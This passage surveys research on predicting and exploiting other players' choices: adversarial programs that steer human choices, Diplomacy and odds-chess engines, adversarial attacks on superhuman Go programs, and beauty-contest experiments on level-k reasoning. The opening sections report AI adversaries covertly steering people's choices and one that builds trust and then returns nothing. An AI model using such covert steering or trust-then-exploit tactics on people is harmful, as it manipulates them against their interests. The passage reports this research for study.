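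The adversary got around this limit by predicting people's choices. When a person was likely to choose the target, it placed rewards on the other square, where they counted towards the 25 but the person was unlikely to find them. It also rewarded the target often at the start, then occasionally, and more often again if the person began to choose the other square. The 157 participants chose the target 70 percent of the time. The researchers did not run a separate control group and compared this with 50 percent, the rate they would expect if people responded equally to equal numbers of rewards.

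The researchers also built an adversary for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. The table shows how often each adversary's opponent chose the target in simulations.

| Adversary trained to steer | Q-learning chose the target | The imitation of people chose the target |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 73.4% | 58.1% |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% |

An adversary with the wrong model kept less than a third of the gain over 50 percent. An accurate model of how people learn therefore helped much more than a general ability to manipulate a learner. The drop from 76.4 percent against the imitation to 70 percent against real people also gives a rough idea of how much errors in the model weaken the adversary, though the training data came from a different group of people.

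A model of people can also be built without machine learning. In an academic competition, teams designed ways to allocate the rewards in the same task, with 100 choices per person and the same limit of 25 rewards on each side. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe an entry based on the idea that people like regularity. It rewarded the target at regular intervals that slowly lengthened, and broke off the pattern whenever the person tried the other side. The 262 people who faced it chose the target 69.8 percent of the time, almost exactly the trained adversary's rate.

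The competition tested 3,521 people, and accounts differ on what worked best. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their two versions beat every other entry. The organisers, in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), conclude that mathematical models of choice worked better than psychological principles, and Technion UK (2025) names a model called CATIE as the basis of the most effective schedule. These accounts could all be true if the organisers compared only schedules fixed in advance. The pattern-based entry, which reacted to each person's choices, beat the best fixed schedule by about 5 percentage points.

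Steering seems to have cost people a little money. Among those who faced the pattern-based entry, people who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, and the others found 24.6.

The second task in the 2020 study tested self-control. People saw 350 shapes, one after another, and had to press a key for 90 percent of them and hold back for the rest. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It received no information about how the person was doing, so it had to rely on how people generally behave. It placed more of the "hold back" shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but spread them out enough that people did not become alert. The 139 people who saw this order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for those who saw a random order. The researchers excluded anyone with 32 or more errors in either condition.

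The third task was closer to a real transaction. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with the program. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the program chose to return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the tripled amount. Both sides can gain if the person trusts the program and the program repays enough.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two sides' earnings equal. They tested the profit-seeking adversary on 209 people, the fair one on 155, and a program that repaid at random on 232. The profit-seeking adversary first made large repayments to build trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the fair adversary or the random program. The fair adversary left a significantly smaller gap between its earnings and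 the person's than the other two did.

These adversaries had advantages that a poker player lacks. In the first two tasks, the program controlled the rewards or the order of events, and the people could not hurt it. Nobody told them that anything was trying to influence them, they played for cents, and each session was short. The rock-paper-scissors experiments suggest that people who keep losing to an opponent would start to adapt.

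People also differ in how easily a program can steer them. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted very small neural networks to behaviour in the first two tasks. In the task with two squares, the adversary changed how people responded to a choice that earned nothing, but not how they responded to a reward. A person's ordinary pattern of play predicted how far the adversary could shift these responses (a correlation of −0.60). *Human adaptation to adaptive machines* (2023) studies repeated games in which both sides keep learning, and tests algorithms that let the machine influence which outcome the game settles on.

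### Diplomacy: learning how people cooperate

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for a majority of 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They all move at once, and players rarely do well without help from others. In no-press Diplomacy, players cannot send messages, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

*No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the first successful neural network for no-press Diplomacy, which was trained to imitate the players in more than 150,000 human games. The network beat the best programs that followed hand-written rules.

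In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook AI trained a Diplomacy agent, DORA, entirely through self-play, without human games. It became superhuman in a two-player, zero-sum version, but in the full game it played poorly with anyone but copies of itself, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). The difference fits the theory, because an equilibrium strategy has no performance guarantee with more than two players. Players who have learned in isolation may settle on conventions that nobody else follows, such as which moves count as an offer of peace.

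The 2022 paper describes a replacement that keeps self-play but penalises moves that people would be unlikely to make. With a penalty of this kind, the agent chooses each possible move a with a probability proportional to

h(a) × e^(u(a)/λ)

where h(a) is how often the imitation of people would choose the move, u(a) is the result the agent expects from it, and λ sets how strongly the agent sticks to human habits. Suppose people choose move A 80 percent of the time and move B 20 percent, but the agent expects a score of 0.3 from A and 0.5 from B. With λ = 1, it still chooses A 77 percent of the time. With λ = 0.1, it chooses B 65 percent of the time. As λ approaches zero, it always chooses B and ignores what people do.

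During training, the agent applies the rule to all seven players. It therefore models the others as roughly human but somewhat better than the average person at picking good moves. Earlier work found that this kind of rule predicts human moves at least as well as pure imitation does, and produces much stronger play.

The builders entered two versions of the agent, called Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both scored higher on average than every person who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third on a rating system that adjusts for opponents' strength.

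Later in 2022, Meta's Cicero played the full game with written negotiation. It combined a similar planning method with a language model that wrote its messages. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game.

Together, these agents' results suggest that knowledge of human habits matters much more in seven-player Diplomacy than in two-player poker. The comparison is imperfect because most of the evidence against DORA comes from games with other programs, many of which had learned to imitate people. The tournaments also do not show how much Diplodocus and Cicero gained by exploiting people's mistakes and how much they gained by being easy to cooperate with. Both agents relied mainly on a model of how people in general play.

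### Chess without a queen

Chess engines have been far stronger than any person for about two decades, so people now play them at odds, meaning the engine starts without one of its pieces. Players usually value a knight at three pawns, a rook at five and a queen at nine. A perfect player with an extra queen would almost certainly win, whatever the other side did.

Equilibrium therefore doesn't help an engine that gives queen odds. If every move loses against perfect play, every move is equally good by that standard. The engine has to choose moves that make a human mistake more likely, for instance by avoiding exchanges and keeping the position complicated, even if those moves would lose faster against a perfect opponent.

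Volunteers on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned chess by self-play, have built a family of programs for this purpose. They began with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine assume its opponent is weaker. They then trained new networks for particular odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) explains that in the training games, the original engine started without one of its knights and played against another engine that emulated strong human play.

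*One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that the specially trained networks were much stronger than contempt alone. This is the closest the chess evidence has to a controlled comparison, because both versions start from the same engine. But the training also gave the networks practice in positions with a missing piece, which the original engine rarely saw, so some of the improvement may not come from modelling people.

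By December 2025, the programs had played just over a million games on the website Lichess, about 700,000 of them at queen odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that a person needs to be about as strong as an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even at queen odds in blitz, where each player has a few minutes.

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, has played three handicap matches against Leela. Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura drew at queen odds in bullet chess, which is even faster than blitz. He lost 14–2 at knight odds in blitz and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds, although he had the first move in eight of the 14 rook-odds games. Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference, but Kaufman notes that the program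 was running on better hardware by then.

Fast games exaggerate the machine's advantage, since people blunder more when they are short of time. But even with an hour each, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin lost a game at knight odds. These results reflect both the value of predicting human errors and the engine's far greater calculating ability, and nobody has measured the two separately. They do show that a player can regularly win from a position that is lost under equilibrium play, because the opponent is human.

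### People exploiting superhuman Go programs

Superhuman game-playing programs can also be exploited. KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat KataGo. These adversaries won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

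They beat KataGo without playing Go well. A player captures stones by surrounding them completely. Their most effective method was to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones around one of their groups, and then to surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring, a mistake that a competent amateur would avoid.

The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Expert human players also learned it by studying the adversary's games, and then consistently beat superhuman programs without computer help during play.

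Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so an equilibrium strategy would have been safe from this. KataGo's self-play had produced a strategy that beat nearly everyone but was still highly exploitable. The weakness stayed hidden because neither people nor copies of KataGo happened to play in a way that exposed it. The adversaries that found it had two advantages that the professionals who faced Libratus lacked, a fixed opponent and unlimited games against it.

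KataGo's developers responded by adding games of this kind to its training. Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness remained in versions trained to resist the attack. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tested three broader defences. They trained the program on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, trained it in repeated rounds against new adversaries, and replaced its neural network with a different design. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with new variations on the ring.

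## Beauty-contest experiments in laboratories and newspapers

When a crowd plays the beauty contest with p = 2/3 for the first time, the average guess usually falls between about 19 and 37, so the winning number lies between about 13 and 25. Because crowds differ this much, a guess that does well in one contest can do badly in another.

### Four rounds with students

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had students in Bonn play in groups of 15 to 18. Three groups played with p = 1/2, four with p = 2/3 and three with p = 4/3. The students sat far apart in a classroom and wrote their numbers on cards. After each of the four rounds, the experimenter wrote all the numbers, the mean and the target on the blackboard, without names. The winner of each round received 20 German marks (about $13), and the others received nothing.

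The table compares the first-round results with one and two steps of level-k reasoning from a starting point of 50.

| p | Players | Mean | Target | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 48 | 27.05 | 13.5 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| 2/3 | 67 | 36.73 | 24.5 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 4/3 | 51 | 60.12 | 80.2 | 66.7 | 88.9 |

When p was below 1, nobody chose 0 in the first round, and only 6 percent of players chose a number below 10. Nearly half the choices were close to the numbers that one or two steps of reasoning would produce, and no more than about a tenth of players reasoned three or more steps.

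In both versions with p below 1, the best choice was close to two steps of reasoning, and many players chose numbers near it. With p = 1/2, nearly 30 percent of players chose a number between 11 and 15, the most popular range. With p = 2/3, about 25 percent chose a number between 20 and 25, the second most popular range. These players did well without any information about the group, but they were competing for the prize with many others who chose similar numbers.

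The numbers then fell quickly. From one round to the next, players lowered their number in 135 of 144 cases with p = 1/2, and in 163 of 201 cases with p = 2/3. By the fourth round, more than half the players with p = 1/2 chose a number below 1, though only three of the 48 chose 0.

Players' numbers fell over the rounds, but this does not necessarily show that they were learning to reason more deeply, because two steps of reasoning remained the most common choice in every round. After the first round, Nagel counted steps from the previous round's mean, which was the players' new starting point. If that mean was 30 and p is 2/3, for example, one step leads to 20 and two steps to 13.3.

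Nagel concludes that most players did not reason more deeply over time. But a minority may have done so. Between the second and fourth rounds, the share of players who reasoned three or more steps rose from 29 to 44 percent with p = 1/2, and from 19 to 33 percent with p = 2/3.

Nagel proposes a simpler explanation, in which players adjusted by comparing their last number with the one that would have won. Those who had gone too far below the earlier mean went less far below the next one, and those who had not gone far enough went further. On average, 73 percent of the adjustments in a session fitted this rule.

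With p = 4/3, players could win by choosing 100 from the second round on, and 68 percent chose it in the fourth round. The best number kept changing when p was below 1, and a few careless or mischievous players could change it a lot. In one group with p = 1/2, half the players chose 0.57 or less in the last round, but a few very high numbers raised the mean to 13.0 and so the target to 6.5, more than ten times the median choice.

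### Contests in newspapers and magazines

Nagel's students had about five minutes to choose a number. In 1997, three publications ran the game with p = 2/3 and gave their readers one to two weeks. The *Financial Times* offered two business-class tickets from London to New York or Chicago. *Expansión*, a Spanish business daily, offered 100,000 pesetas (about $800), and *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, a German science magazine, offered 1,000 marks (about $600).

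Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues compared the results in a 1999 working paper, *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, which later appeared in the *American Economic Review* (Bosch-Domènech, Montalvo and colleagues, 2002). The 1,476 entrants in the *Financial Times* chose 18.91 on average, and the winning number was 13. In *Expansión*, 3,696 entrants averaged 25.47, and the winning number was 16.99. In *Spektrum*, 2,728 entrants averaged 22.08, and the winning number was 14.7.

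The most popular numbers in all three contests were 33, 22 and the equilibrium choice of 0 or 1. (*Expansión* accepted only numbers from 1 to 100, so its equilibrium was 1. The *Financial Times* accepted only whole numbers, so both 0 and 1 were equilibria.) The researchers found no comment from an entrant who stopped at exactly four steps. People who went beyond two or three steps usually saw where the sequence led and continued to the equilibrium. The paper's title refers to this pattern.

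Part of the difference between the averages came from careless entries. The *Financial Times* received fewer numbers above 50 than *Spektrum* or *Expansión*, perhaps because its instructions included an example in which 20 won. When the researchers excluded numbers above 50, the *Financial Times* results did not differ significantly from *Spektrum*'s. One *Expansión* entrant emailed friends asking them to enter 100 and pass the message on, apparently to raise the average and win with a high number. The researchers think such schemes had little effect.

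Many *Spektrum* readers also explained their choices. The researchers took a random sample of 50 who had described the equilibrium correctly. Of these, 21 (42 percent) chose a number from 0 to 1 and lost. The other 29 allowed for readers who would not reason that far, but 19 of them still chose a number below 10, which was too low. The 50 readers' average choice was 6, further from the target of 14.7 than the average of all entries, 22. Nagel and colleagues suggest that people who choose the equilibrium may wrongly assume that others reason as they do.

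An eighth-grade mathematics class in Göttingen made the same mistake. The pupils worked out that anyone could keep multiplying by 2/3, and they argued about how many other readers would notice. One pupil thought the magazine's readers must be quite sophisticated, and the class entered 0.0228623.

In *Spektrum*'s contest, 21 entrants reported that they had first tried the game on friends, relatives or school classes. About half of them chose a number between 12 and 17, compared with 14 percent of all entrants. One ran his own internet contest with 150 players, in which the winning number was 14.81. He entered 14.2 in the magazine's contest and came close to winning. If he had entered 14.81, he would have missed the target by less than 0.1.

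Such a trial is an opponent model built from a small sample of similar people. The comparison probably exaggerates how much the trials helped, because the readers who ran them may already have been more careful than others.

Even an accurate forecast was worth little in the *Spektrum* contest, because hundreds of other entrants had made one too. About 380 entrants chose a number between 12 and 17. A reader who ran a trial had an even chance of choosing a number in that range. If everyone in the range was equally likely to win, that reader had about one chance in 760 of winning, compared with one in 2,728 for the average entrant. With a prize of 1,000 marks, the trial raised a reader's expected winnings from about 0.4 marks to 1.3.

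### A Danish newspaper and 6,000 chess players

Øvlisen and his supervisor, Jean-Robert Tyran, ran a later contest in the Danish newspaper *Politiken* with 19,196 entrants. In *Essays in Bounded Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, Øvlisen (2009) reports an average of 32.4 and a target of 21.6. Only about 2 percent of the entrants chose 0, while more than 8 percent chose numbers above 66.7, the highest possible target. Øvlisen and Tyran think the average was higher than in the earlier newspaper contests because *Politiken* has a more varied readership.

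About a year later, they invited the entrants back and randomly assigned them to different versions of the game. One group of 1,625 played the original version again, knowing the earlier average and target. Their average was 21.7 and the target was 14.4, so the number that won the first contest would have been about 7 too high.

Players could also open a chart of all the earlier guesses. Those who did came about 4.5 points closer to the new target than those who did not, after adjusting for earlier accuracy, education, income, age and sex. More interested or able players may have been more likely to open the chart, but in another version, where the earlier guesses were irrelevant, players who opened it did not do significantly better. This suggests that the information itself helped.

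Skill at a strategic game does not seem to help much with predicting a crowd. Bühren and Frank (2009), in *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest*, recruited players through the chess website ChessBase. The average guess was 32.2 and the target was 21.48, almost the same as in the *Politiken* contest. The 28 grandmasters averaged 32.96, slightly higher than the whole field. In a preliminary analysis, stronger players came closer to the target, but only by about one point for every 333 rating points.

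The three best guesses were 21.473, 21.463 and 21.46. Two of the players who made them expected most people to choose about 33, so they reasoned one step further. The player with the best guess had first tried the question on several groups, including mathematics classes.

### One step beyond the average

These results seem to support a simple rule, that the winner reasons exactly one level beyond the crowd. If "the crowd" means the average number, the rule is true by arithmetic. The depth of a number x can be defined as

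d(x) = ln(x/50) / ln(p)

which is 0 for 50, 1 for 50p and 2 for 50p². If the mean of all the numbers is m, the target is pm, and its depth is

ln(pm/50) / ln(p) = 1 + ln(m/50) / ln(p)

The target is therefore always one step deeper than the mean, even if all the players choose at random. No experiment could have produced a different result, so the rule is not evidence about how winners think. The experiments did measure the depth of the mean, which was different for each crowd.

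| Contest (p = 2/3) | Mean | Target | Depth of mean | Depth of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students | 36.73 | 24.5 | 0.76 | 1.76 |
| *Politiken* | 32.41 | 21.6 | 1.07 | 2.07 |
| Chess players | 32.22 | 21.5 | 1.08 | 2.08 |
| *Expansión* | 25.47 | 17.0 | 1.66 | 2.66 |
| *Spektrum* | 22.08 | 14.7 | 2.02 | 3.02 |
| *Financial Times* | 18.91 | 12.6 | 2.40 | 3.40 |

A player who always took two steps of reasoning would have guessed very close to the target in *Politiken* and among the chess players, but almost 10 too high in the *Financial Times*.

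The rule can also be false if "the crowd" means the typical player. Suppose 80 people in a crowd of 100 name 22.2 and the other 20 name 100. The mean is 37.8 and the target is 25.2, so the 80 share the prize. They win by reasoning exactly as far as the typical player, because the careless players raised the target close to 22.2. Something similar happened in Nagel's first round with p = 1/2, where the target fell within the most popular range.

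### How far different groups reason

The average choice doesn't show how many people took each number of steps. To estimate this, Nagel and colleagues combined the three newspaper contests with 14 smaller experiments. They treated the choices as a mixture of four bell curves, plus an even spread from 0 to 100 for people who chose arbitrarily. They fixed one curve near the equilibrium and estimated the centres of the other three from the combined data. The estimates were 33.5, 22.6 and 13.5, close to the 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 that level-k reasoning predicts.

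The table gives the estimated percentage of each group at each level.

| Group | People | Arbitrary | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Near equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a laboratory | 86 | 34 | 38 | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| Students in class | 138 | 31 | 20 | 27 | 9 | 14 |
| Students with a week at home | 119 | 23 | 22 | 12 | 36 | 7 |
| Internet newsgroup | 150 | 25 | 12 | 19 | 13 | 30 |
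| Newspaper readers | 7,889 | 27 | 11 | 23 | 12 | 27 |
| Economists and game theory students | 146 | 11 | 17 | 10 | 8 | 55 |

The winning numbers in the newspaper experiments were closest to the number reached by three steps of reasoning, but more than twice as many readers chose a number near the equilibrium as chose one near three steps. The winners therefore took fewer steps than the largest group of strategic players. They won because they allowed for the readers who chose arbitrarily, about a quarter of the total, and the third who took only one or two steps.

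The cognitive hierarchy model describes a whole group with a single parameter. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume that the share of players who take k steps is

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. This is a Poisson distribution. With τ = 1.5, 22 percent of players take no steps, 33 percent take one, 25 percent take two, 13 percent take three and 7 percent take more. Each player knows the relative sizes of the lower levels.

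In a large crowd with p = 2/3 and τ = 1.5, players who take one step of reasoning choose 33.3, those who take two choose 26.7, and those who take three choose 23.9. With more steps, the choices level off at about 22.3, which is also the target, two-thirds of the crowd's average of 33.5. The deepest reasoners in this model win because their beliefs about the crowd are nearly accurate, whereas a level-5 player in the level-k model chooses 6.6 and loses.

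Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for 24 sets of beauty-contest data. The estimates have a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.3, although the paper's introduction gives 1.61 as the median. The table lists some of the groups.

| Group | People | Average number | Estimated steps (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech board | 73 | 42.6 | 0.5 |
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| 80-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
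| US high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Economics PhDs | 16 | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Caltech students | 42 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |

Most of these samples are small, so the estimates are rough. For the chief executives, for example, the 90 percent confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 1.8. But people trained in economics or mathematics clearly tend to choose lower numbers. Game theorists chose 0 most often, but it was still a poor choice because their average was 19.1, which made the target 12.7.

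The model matches each group's average because Camerer and colleagues chose τ to fit that average, so the rest of the distribution is a better test. For Nagel's students with p = 2/3, the model predicts a standard deviation of 19.4, and the actual figure was 20.0. It does much worse with newspaper readers, for whom it predicts a standard deviation of 10.6 and a most common choice of 24. The actual standard deviation was 20.2, and the most common choice was 1. The model leaves out people who reason all the way to the equilibrium and forget that others will not, though these were among the easiest players to beat.

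The rules of the game also affect how far people reason. Camerer and colleagues reanalysed a 1998 study by Teck-Hua Ho, Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt, in which students played in groups of seven. With p = 0.7, players averaged 38.9 in the first round, and the model's estimate is one step of reasoning. With p = 0.9, they averaged 49.4, and the estimate is only 0.1. In two other versions, where p was above 1 and the equilibrium was 200, players averaged 152 and 150, about what random choices would average, though they learned quickly when they played again.

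Higher stakes may encourage people to think harder. In a variant with an equilibrium of 72, the estimated number of steps of reasoning was about twice as high when the experimenters paid $4 per player in each round instead of $1. However, only 14 people played for the higher amount.

### What a number reveals about the player

The experiments record the numbers people choose, and the levels of reasoning are an interpretation of those numbers. Grosskopf and Nagel point out that a player who can think only three steps ahead chooses the same number as a perfect reasoner who expects everyone else to think two steps ahead. Someone who wants to win a single contest can ignore the difference, since only the numbers count. But the difference matters for predicting what people will do when the game changes, because a perfect reasoner would adapt immediately.

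People in larger groups might choose positive numbers because their own reasoning is limited, or because they expect other people's to be. Grosskopf and Nagel separated these explanations with a two-player contest, where 0 cannot lose whatever the other player chooses. Only 13 of 132 students (9.85 percent) chose 0 in the first round, and 28 chose a number above 50. Most people who choose positive numbers in larger groups therefore probably do so because their own reasoning is limited.

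This result also counts against the cognitive hierarchy model. The model predicts that everyone who takes at least one step of reasoning will choose 0 in a two-player contest, which would be 78 percent of players with τ = 1.5. Camerer and colleagues acknowledge that far fewer people do. Grosskopf and Nagel think players start from a prominent number such as 50 and adjust it, without looking for a choice that wins whatever the other player does.

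The students in this experiment stayed in the same pairs for ten rounds. Among students who saw their partner's number after every round, 74 percent chose 0 in the tenth, compared with 26 percent of those who learned only whether they had won and 25 percent of those who got no feedback. Some of those who reached 0 still didn't understand why it won. One student wrote in the last round that his partner always won with 0, so he wanted to see whether it would work for him too.

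Some students played four rounds in a large group before they played in pairs. If they had understood the difference between the games, they would have lowered their numbers when they switched to the two-player game, but most raised them. A minority of students do seem to have understood it. Eight of the 34 who played in pairs first, with full feedback, went from 0 to a higher number when they joined the large group.

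Øvlisen and Tyran ran a similar test with 1,520 of the *Politiken* entrants, who played against a computer that chose a number at random. The instructions explained this, so the players did not have to guess how their opponent would reason. Even so, only 12 percent named 0.

The 175 people who chose 0 in the second contest had averaged 18.8 in the original newspaper contest, while the other participants had averaged 33.5. Only two of the 175 had chosen 0 the first time, so the others may have been allowing for other people's mistakes. But 45 percent of the 175 had been more than 5 points below the target. Like the *Spektrum* readers who described the equilibrium, many had overestimated how far other players would reason. Some may have understood the game only later, from an explanation that the newspaper published after the first contest and that was linked in the invitation to the second.

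Estimates of depth also depend on assumptions. Nagel and colleagues point out that Ho, Camerer and Weigelt's method gives very different results if players at each level have different beliefs about the others. Another assumption is that reasoning starts from 50. Nagel found that a starting point of 100 explained her data less well. Øvlisen let some players choose any number up to 180. Their choices were very different, but they fitted the level-k pattern once he scaled the steps to the larger range. This supports a starting point in the middle of whatever range players are given.

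The level-k model predicts choices less well in some related games. In *Robustness of Level-k Reasoning in Generalized Beauty Contest Games*, Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009) varied how much players gained from matching one another and whether they all had the same information. They found that the model's accuracy depended considerably on both.

A person's level is not a stable trait either. Only about a quarter of the *Politiken* entrants who played the same game twice took the same number of steps both times, with steps in the second contest counted from the first contest's average. The crowd was much more regular, and its average fell from 32.4 to 21.7, almost exactly one step. A forecaster who expected everyone to take one more step would have been wrong about most individuals but would have predicted the new target to within 0.1.

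## Who profits from other people's limited reasoning: experiments with informed players and market data

Economists have run guessing games in which some players have played before, score higher on intelligence tests, or know who their opponents are. Players with these advantages often win more. In one experiment, experienced players won almost three times as often as newcomers. Studies of film studios, power companies and hedge funds suggest that similar advantages pay off in real markets, but there it is much harder to separate the effect of good prediction from the effects of size or private information.

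### Experienced players against newcomers

In *Competing Against Experienced and Inexperienced Players*, Slonim (2005) had people who had already played a guessing game compete with newcomers. The newcomers chose much the same numbers whether or not their opponents had experience. Experienced players quickly learned to adjust to their opponents' experience, and play stopped moving towards the equilibrium whenever newcomers joined.

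In *Does experience always pay?* (Slonim and Leider, 2006), one experienced player faced two newcomers at a time. The experienced players won 58.3 percent of the games and the newcomers 20.3 percent. Equally skilled players would each have won a third. The experienced players won 85 percent of the time in the first round against new opponents, but their advantage shrank in later rounds. Eight of the ten experienced players earned more than the newcomers they faced, so experience clearly helped, but ten people are too few to estimate precisely how much.

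Experience teaches a player how the game works and also how beginners tend to play it. These win rates combine the two.

### Knowing who the opponents are

In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) changed what players knew about their opponents in a beauty contest with p = 2/3, groups of eight and a $10 prize. Undergraduates who played each other chose 35.1 on average. Those who faced seven economics graduate students trained in such games chose 28.6, and those who faced seven computers choosing at random chose 34.3.

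The version with computers separates reasoning from information, because the students knew exactly how their opponents would choose. Anyone who could reason at least one step ahead should have named about 32. Only 49 percent chose a number from 30 to 37, so about half failed to use the information they had, even though it was all they needed.

Another 54 students each chose eight numbers, for groups that ranged from seven computers to seven graduate students. About 43 percent of them lowered their numbers as graduate students replaced computers, from an average of 34.3 to 16.2. A further 44 percent raised and lowered theirs with no clear pattern. The students who lowered their numbers could infer only the direction to move from the information they had. They still had to guess how low the graduate students would go, and Agranov and colleagues note that they guessed wrongly. The experiment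 recorded choices rather than winnings, so it doesn't show how much the adjustment was worth.

Rampal (2016), in *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, studied a winner-take-all game in which players take turns. Experienced players knew a strategy that was certain to win, but they gave it up more often, to try for a higher payoff, when they learned that their opponent was inexperienced. They faced a small-scale version of the poker designers' choice between equilibrium and exploitative play. If, for example, the safe strategy pays $6 and the gamble pays $10 or nothing, the gamble is worth taking only if it succeeds more than 60 percent of the time.

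### Cognitive ability and earnings

*Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium* (Gill and Prowse, 2016) provides the most detailed evidence on earnings. Gill and Prowse gave 780 students a test of abstract reasoning and told each one whether they and their opponents had scored in the top or bottom half. The students then played ten rounds in fixed groups of three, with p = 0.7 and a $6 prize in each round.

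In groups that mixed the two halves, the high scorers earned $3.56 more over the ten rounds than the low scorers, or about 20 percent more. The gap grew from 11 cents in the first round, which could easily be chance, to 79 cents in the last. High and low scorers chose nearly the same numbers on average throughout, so the high scorers won by better matching their number to each round, not simply by choosing lower numbers.

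Gill and Prowse fitted a level-k model to these choices, in which a level-0 player repeats the group's average from the previous round and each higher level multiplies that average by 0.7 once more. They then simulated what a player at each level would earn in rounds 2 to 10. The table gives the results for a high scorer in a mixed group. The average player in the experiment earned $18 over those rounds.

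| Level | Number chosen, as a share of the last average | Simulated earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $8.69 |
| 1 | 70% | $14.75 |
| 2 | 49% | $21.22 |
| 3 | 34% | $24.27 |
| 4 | 24% | $23.42 |

The high scorers in these groups averaged level 1.76 and the low scorers 1.52, so both would have earned more by reasoning further. Many entrants in the newspaper contests lost by reasoning too many steps ahead, but the groups here had only three members, so one player's number could noticeably move the target. Suppose the last average was 30 and the two opponents play at levels 1 and 2, naming 21 and 14.7. A level-4 player names 7.2, which pulls the target down to 10.0 and wins. In a large crowd split evenly between levels 1 and 2, the target would stay at 12.5 and the same player would lose to everyone at level 2.

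Two differences help explain the high scorers' advantage. In the mixed groups, an estimated 60 percent of high scorers moved up a level during the session, compared with 28 percent of low scorers. When Gill and Prowse removed this kind of learning from the model, it no longer reproduced the widening gap in earnings. High scorers also reasoned further when they faced more high scorers, while low scorers made no significant adjustment, although both had the same information about their opponents.

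Gill and Prowse gave 270 of the students personality questionnaires, and those who were more agreeable and emotionally stable also earned more. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on this trait earned about 13 cents more a round, compared with about 11 cents for the same difference in the reasoning score. Gill and Prowse point to research that links agreeableness to skill at working out what other people think, which might explain the result.

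### Teams against individuals

Teams have a similar advantage over individuals. Kocher and Sutter (2005), in *The Decision Maker Matters*, found that small groups learn the beauty contest faster than individuals and earn significantly more when they compete against them. Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012), who review this and related experiments in *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?*, note that teams and individuals choose similar numbers in the first round, but teams then respond faster to feedback and become good at guessing what individuals will choose.

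Sutter (2004) found in *An experimental beauty-contest game with teams of different size* that teams of four did better than pairs, but pairs did no better than single players.

In *Individual or team decision-making* (2006), Martin Kocher, Sabine Strauß and Matthias Sutter let people choose whether to play alone or in a team, and about 60 percent chose a team. Team members earned 13.20 euros on average, and individuals earned 7.40. Less able people were more likely to join a team, so the gap does not simply reflect stronger players choosing teams.

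Teams do not always do better than individuals. In some auctions for an item of uncertain value, teams are more likely to bid too much, although Kugler and colleagues also describe experiments in which teams overbid less.

### When both sides can gain

The prize in a beauty contest is fixed, so one player can win it only if others don't. Slonim and Leider tested whether experience also raises players' earnings in four games where the total winnings can grow or shrink. In one of these, the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim an amount between $0.80 and $2.00. Both receive the lower claim, but whoever made it gets a 50-cent bonus and the other pays a 50-cent penalty. The only equilibrium is for both to claim $0.80, though they would earn far more if both claimed $2.00.

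Experienced players gained no significant advantage over newcomers in any of the four games. They earned 2 and 6 percent more in two versions of the traveler's dilemma, 1 percent less in a game about contributing to a common fund, and 3 percent less in a game that rewarded coordination. Of the 78 experienced players, 36 earned more than their newcomer partners and 31 earned less. Slonim and Leider suggest that some experienced players may have tried to take more for themselves while others tried to increase the total. Experience can help both sides. In the version of the traveler's dilemma with a fixed partner, pairs with one experienced player earned 21 percent more than pairs of newcomers.

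These results support Konnikova's doubt about applying lessons from poker to dealings in which both sides can gain. However, the players had only brief experience, from two or three earlier sets of rounds.

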